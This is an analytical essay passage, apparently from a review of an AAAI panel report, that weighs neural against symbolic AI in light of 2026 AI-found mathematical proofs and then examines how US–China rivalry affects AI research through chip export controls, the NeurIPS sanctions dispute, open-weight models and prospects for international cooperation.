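Deep learning may dominate simply because it works better. Even supporters of a variety of methods accept part of this. David Danks, one of Jensen's co-authors, said it is natural for methods to go in and out of favor, according to the Computing Community Consortium's write-up of an event where he spoke.

Mathematical results from 2026 make the objection much stronger. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. In the same month, one of Anthropic's models found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, according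 to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026).

The second result is awkward for anyone who sees logic as the preserve of symbolic AI. The problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and the panel's reasoning chapter counts programs that solve such problems among the successes of symbolic methods. A neural network has now advanced the theory of one of symbolic AI's own central problems. (The hypothesis concerns how running time grows with the size of the formula, so the new algorithm need not beat existing programs in practice.)

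A defender of symbolic methods can reply that Lean, a symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, checked several of these proofs. The panel's reasoning chapter describes LLM reasoning as "plausible", with no guarantee of correctness. Lean supplies that guarantee, at a scale human referees can't match. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to put the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, into computer-checked form. It reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that the work exposed errors in the published arguments.

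The reply is right about checking, but checking a proof is different from finding one. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, a day before the Lean version confirmed it. Human mathematicians use Lean too, and nobody concludes from this that half of their thinking is done by rules.

A symbolic checker can also help a model find proofs. A model that submits a draft to Lean, reads the error and tries again is using a symbolic program in its search. If a developer trains a model by rewarding proofs that a checker accepts, the symbolic program has also helped produce the model's skill. The proofs therefore don't show that neural networks can do without symbolic tools. But they are strong evidence against the view that human-level reasoning requires a system to be at least half symbolic, unless "symbolic" is defined broadly enough to include a network that writes out its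 steps in words.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof completely, whereas no program can certify a diagnosis or a legal argument that way. Jensen and colleagues cited weaknesses in planning and causal reasoning as reasons to look beyond deep learning, but their evidence came from a 2023 study and from tests of OpenAI's o1, which is now several generations old. Funders would need newer tests before relying on that evidence.

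Reliability is now a stronger argument for other methods than capability. A hospital or an aircraft maker may want a system whose conclusions it can verify, even if a neural network is more capable on average. Of the respondents on the reasoning theme, 71.7% rated explainability and verifiability as very important, and the proofs of 2026 do not remove that concern.

Choosing which work to fund is still difficult. Klinger and colleagues point out that governments, like researchers, are drawn to whatever promises quick results, and that outsiders struggle to tell which neglected ideas deserve support. Public budgets are also small beside those of the large companies, although they can support more work on methods that don't need thousands of GPUs. Klinger and colleagues list developing benchmarks that capture the strengths of alternative designs as one option. A test that rewarded verifiable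 answers and penalized confident wrong ones more heavily would let symbolic and hybrid systems compete on what they do best.

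## How rivalry between states affects AI research

The last of the report's 17 chapters is "Geopolitical Aspects & Implications of AI", but the claims examined here come from Rossi's introduction. Rossi writes that rivalry between companies and countries may affect global governance and access to research, and that this underlines the need for international cooperation in AI research.

The case for international cooperation on AI research needs more support, because rivalry between states makes cooperation harder as well as more useful. A government that thinks it is ahead may prefer not to cooperate. The case therefore depends partly on how much rivalry harms researchers and what a government would give up by cooperating.

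### Companies, states and "sovereign AI"

Competition between companies already explains a lot of secrecy. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, it said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. That reason applies to a competitor in San Francisco as much as to one in China.

States compete for military and economic advantage, sometimes against the wishes of their own companies. Nvidia, for example, strongly opposed the Biden administration's limits on its foreign sales. Other companies find the rivalry useful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a letter to the US government on AI policy in which OpenAI stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

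A government that isn't trying to beat other countries may still want "sovereign AI", meaning chips, data centres and models that no foreign government or company can cut off. Broadband Breakfast's *American AI in a Changing World* (2025), which reports on an event at Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes governments moving from regulating AI to taking part in its markets. Samm Sacks of Yale said at the event that the United States and China were both grappling with "managed interdependence", the tension between controlling a supply chain and staying connected to it. Sovereign AI could help researchers, since a government that builds data centres can give universities time on them.

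### Chip controls

Rivalry between states affects researchers most directly through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports of advanced American chips need a licence. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply these chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country.

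Chinese companies could still rent access to the restricted chips. A data centre in Malaysia with a non-Chinese owner could buy the chips, and a Chinese company could use them over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited this by requiring licences for chip exports to much of the world, but the Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips then went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

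In November 2026 the department formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a narrower one aimed at the renting of compute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that data centres abroad that supply substantial compute to Chinese companies need licences, and those already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get them. Without special approval, such use can't exceed 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one site or across linked sites.

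This unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The cap is therefore about 760 H100s. At the sustained speed assumed earlier for a university's GPUs, 760 H100s would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations and about one year for a run of 10^25.

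The cap would stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place to train a frontier model quickly, but it would still allow a cluster bigger than the one UT Austin bought in 2024. If BIS applies the rule as described, the rule will hurt large developers much more than academic groups.

US export controls may also affect researchers outside China. Shipments of the covered chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now require a US licence, because BIS sees a high risk that they will end up in Chinese hands. American companies that run data centres in those countries are exempt. It appears that a Brazilian university must wait for a licence to build its own cluster but can rent from an American company straight away. Renting makes the university more dependent on foreign suppliers, which sovereign AI is supposed to prevent. The licence requirement also means that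 money is no longer the only obstacle to public compute in these countries.

The policy is also hard to predict, which is a problem for a university that needs several years to plan and pay for a cluster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion, but the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Trump called both positions acceptable, describing one side as wanting "to be friendly with China" and the other as wanting "a blowup". On 20 November, a day after the new rule took effect, he said the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and threatened "tremendous penalties". He gave no details and had not briefed officials.

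It is unclear how well the controls have worked. In a letter of 12 November, US senators cited estimates that China's most advanced AI is six to nine months behind America's. Chinese companies were renting restricted chips for part of the time the controls were in force, so the estimates alone are weak evidence that the controls preserved America's lead or that years of controls achieved very little. They are also weak evidence of what a well-enforced rule would do.

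### Conferences, visas and co-authors

The clearest case of rivalry disrupting academic work in 2026 involved NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. On 23 March its foundation published a handbook that made submissions subject to US sanctions law, but mistakenly linked to a government search tool that covers many more organisations than the law requires a conference to exclude. Two days later the China Computer Federation told Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide academic services to the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

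On 27 March, China's largest federation of scientists and engineers announced a boycott of NeurIPS, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes the federation's complaint that the conference had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The organisers apologised the same day in a statement, in which they blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and said they had never meant to go beyond their legal obligations.

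An American foundation had been too cautious about an existing rule, which no government had changed, and within four days it faced a national boycott. It also lost reviewers with no connection to the sanctioned organisations. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers. Tan welcomed the correction but still objected to American control over academic publishing.

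The corrected policy still follows US sanctions. The Treasury Department has accepted since 2004 that ordinary peer review and copyediting are legal, but Caixin Global notes that substantially rewriting a paper for a sanctioned party, or writing one with it, could be prohibited. Scientists usually collaborate by writing papers together, so this seriously limits work with a sanctioned company's researchers. It doesn't affect most Chinese universities, only those that are sanctioned themselves.

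Visas are a separate obstacle. Yasser Roudi of King's College London, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because an American visa is so hard to get. The organisers chose Sydney for 2026, so attendees won't need an American visa that year, but sanctions still apply to the foundation wherever it holds the conference. The cost of a visa is also an obstacle for researchers who want to work in the United States. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, includes expensive H-1B work visas among the tools of current American AI policy, according to Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI*.

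These barriers probably don't explain most of the distance between the two countries' researchers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the United States and China have been diverging in both collaboration and the exchange of knowledge since the 2000s, long before Washington restricted AI chips. The growth of Chinese AI research is likely part of the explanation, because a Chinese researcher now has far more potential colleagues at home. China's share of the world's AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025).

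Publication counts are a weak measure of quality, and that study warns against using them to measure geopolitical power. Still, a conference without researchers from the country that produces a third of the literature would be a much worse place to learn what the field is doing.

### Withheld research and open-weight models

Rossi's worry about access to research results is well founded, but companies have been the main cause of restricted access so far. They withheld the training code for most of 2025's notable models without a government order. Rivalry between states gives them a more respectable reason to withhold it, since keeping research from China sounds better than keeping it from a competitor such as Google. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these reasons was behind a company's decision.

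The US government's main attempt to control models themselves was part of the Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that exporters would have needed licences to send the parameters of certain closed models to many countries. The controls covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS also warned cloud providers in its *AI Diffusion Rule* that helping a foreign company train such a model could make them party to a violation.

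The rule would have done academics little harm, because companies weren't giving them the parameters of closed models anyway. Its threshold is also outdated. According to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it, so the rule would have missed many of the models it was meant to cover.

Rivalry has had an odd result for open-weight models, which the controls did not cover. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. An American professor who wants to examine the inner workings of the strongest model available will therefore probably download one from a Chinese developer, which provides better access for this kind of research than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

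Researchers' access to open Chinese models is fragile, because Chinese developers could stop releasing them and American authorities could restrict their use. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so researchers would lose only the newer versions. This is also the main security argument against open release, because a rival's army or a criminal can keep a downloaded model too.

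Nelson objects to treating openness as a yes-or-no matter, because debate then focuses on whether a rival might benefit and neglects accountability and democratic control. Developers have intermediate options, such as giving vetted researchers access to a model's parameters without publishing them, or publishing the training data and methods for a weaker model. Governments also have a competitive reason to favour openness. A panel at the 2025 Brookings event discussed it as a foundation for exporting American AI, on the view that other countries will more readily build on technology they can inspect and change.

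### Whether rivals can afford to cooperate

Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, argued at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that harms from AI cross borders, so keeping it safe takes coordinated international action as well as technical work (summarized in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). A state can't protect itself from another country's unsafe system by regulating only its own companies.

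Verity Harding, who leads a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, thinks the usual talk of an "arms race" makes cooperation look less possible than it is. In a Bennett Institute statement (2024), Harding said this talk hides the role of other countries, and cited the space race as an example of cooperation during a period of rivalry. Harding later led a collection of essays on the metaphor's limits (Harding, Turobov and Coyle, 2026).

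During the space race, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted common limits in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty while both were still trying to reach the Moon, but they didn't fly a joint mission until 1975, when that contest was over. This suggests that agreements on what not to do with AI may be more realistic than joint research on better models.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that people may not find out whether superintelligence is feasible, or how dangerous it is, until relations between states are beyond repair or someone has built a system that people can't control. It therefore calls for governments to set up ways to coordinate before they know whether they will need them. One can find this persuasive without expecting superintelligence. But a hawk can start from the same uncertainty and conclude that the safest course is to stay ahead of rival states.

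The hawk also has a good point about research. If better algorithms drive most progress, a paper that shows how to train a model with half the compute lets a rival do twice as much training with its existing chips. Publishing it could undo much of the effect of an export control. If the American lead is only six to nine months, a pause of that length by the United States alone would erase it.

This counts against one side slowing down alone. If both sides slowed down equally, the gap between them would stay about the same, so the dispute is largely about whether each could check that the other was complying. The risk of cooperating depends on what rivals share, so *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) has the right question in its title. Methods for verifying what a data centre is doing, or for testing whether a model is dangerous, would help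 a rival much less than a better training algorithm would. An agreement would also need these methods. Some tests reveal how to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, so governments would still have to choose carefully which ones to share.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would give governments the option of slowing development later, which is easier to support than an immediate pause. The signatories are also harder to dismiss than most critics, since a slowdown could cost their employers money.

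Trump's position leaves a little room for an international agreement on AI. In November 2026, he accepted guardrails on condition that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation, according to Bloomberg. An agreement that bound China equally could meet Trump's condition, but it probably couldn't have any real force without counting as robust regulation.

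Diplomacy in 2026 made more progress on easier subjects. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China, adopted nine declarations, including a call for a safer digital space for minors, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. No country gains an advantage by leaving children unprotected, so countries give up little by agreeing to protect them. The United Nations held its own dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026), from the same month, found that capabilities were advancing faster than anyone could measure or govern them. Most foreign-policy experts seem to agree. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, report that this was one of the few points their respondents agreed on.

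### Who would have to act

Rossi's call for international cooperation in AI research doesn't name a government, an institution or a first step. Few people would oppose such a general aim before learning what they would have to share. *Pacing the Frontier* is more specific because it asks one government to support one kind of work. However, the effort would also need China, which the signatories can't petition in the same way. Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues went further in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, proposing a new multilateral AI research institute.

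Roudi's suggestion, the smallest and easiest to carry out, is that conference organisers should tell researchers whether they have asked the US Treasury to exempt sanctioned institutions. AAAI runs a large conference and, as an American society, has to follow the same sanctions law. It could ask for exemptions, publish the answer, and have a lawyer check its links before submissions open, without waiting for the US and China to reach an agreement.
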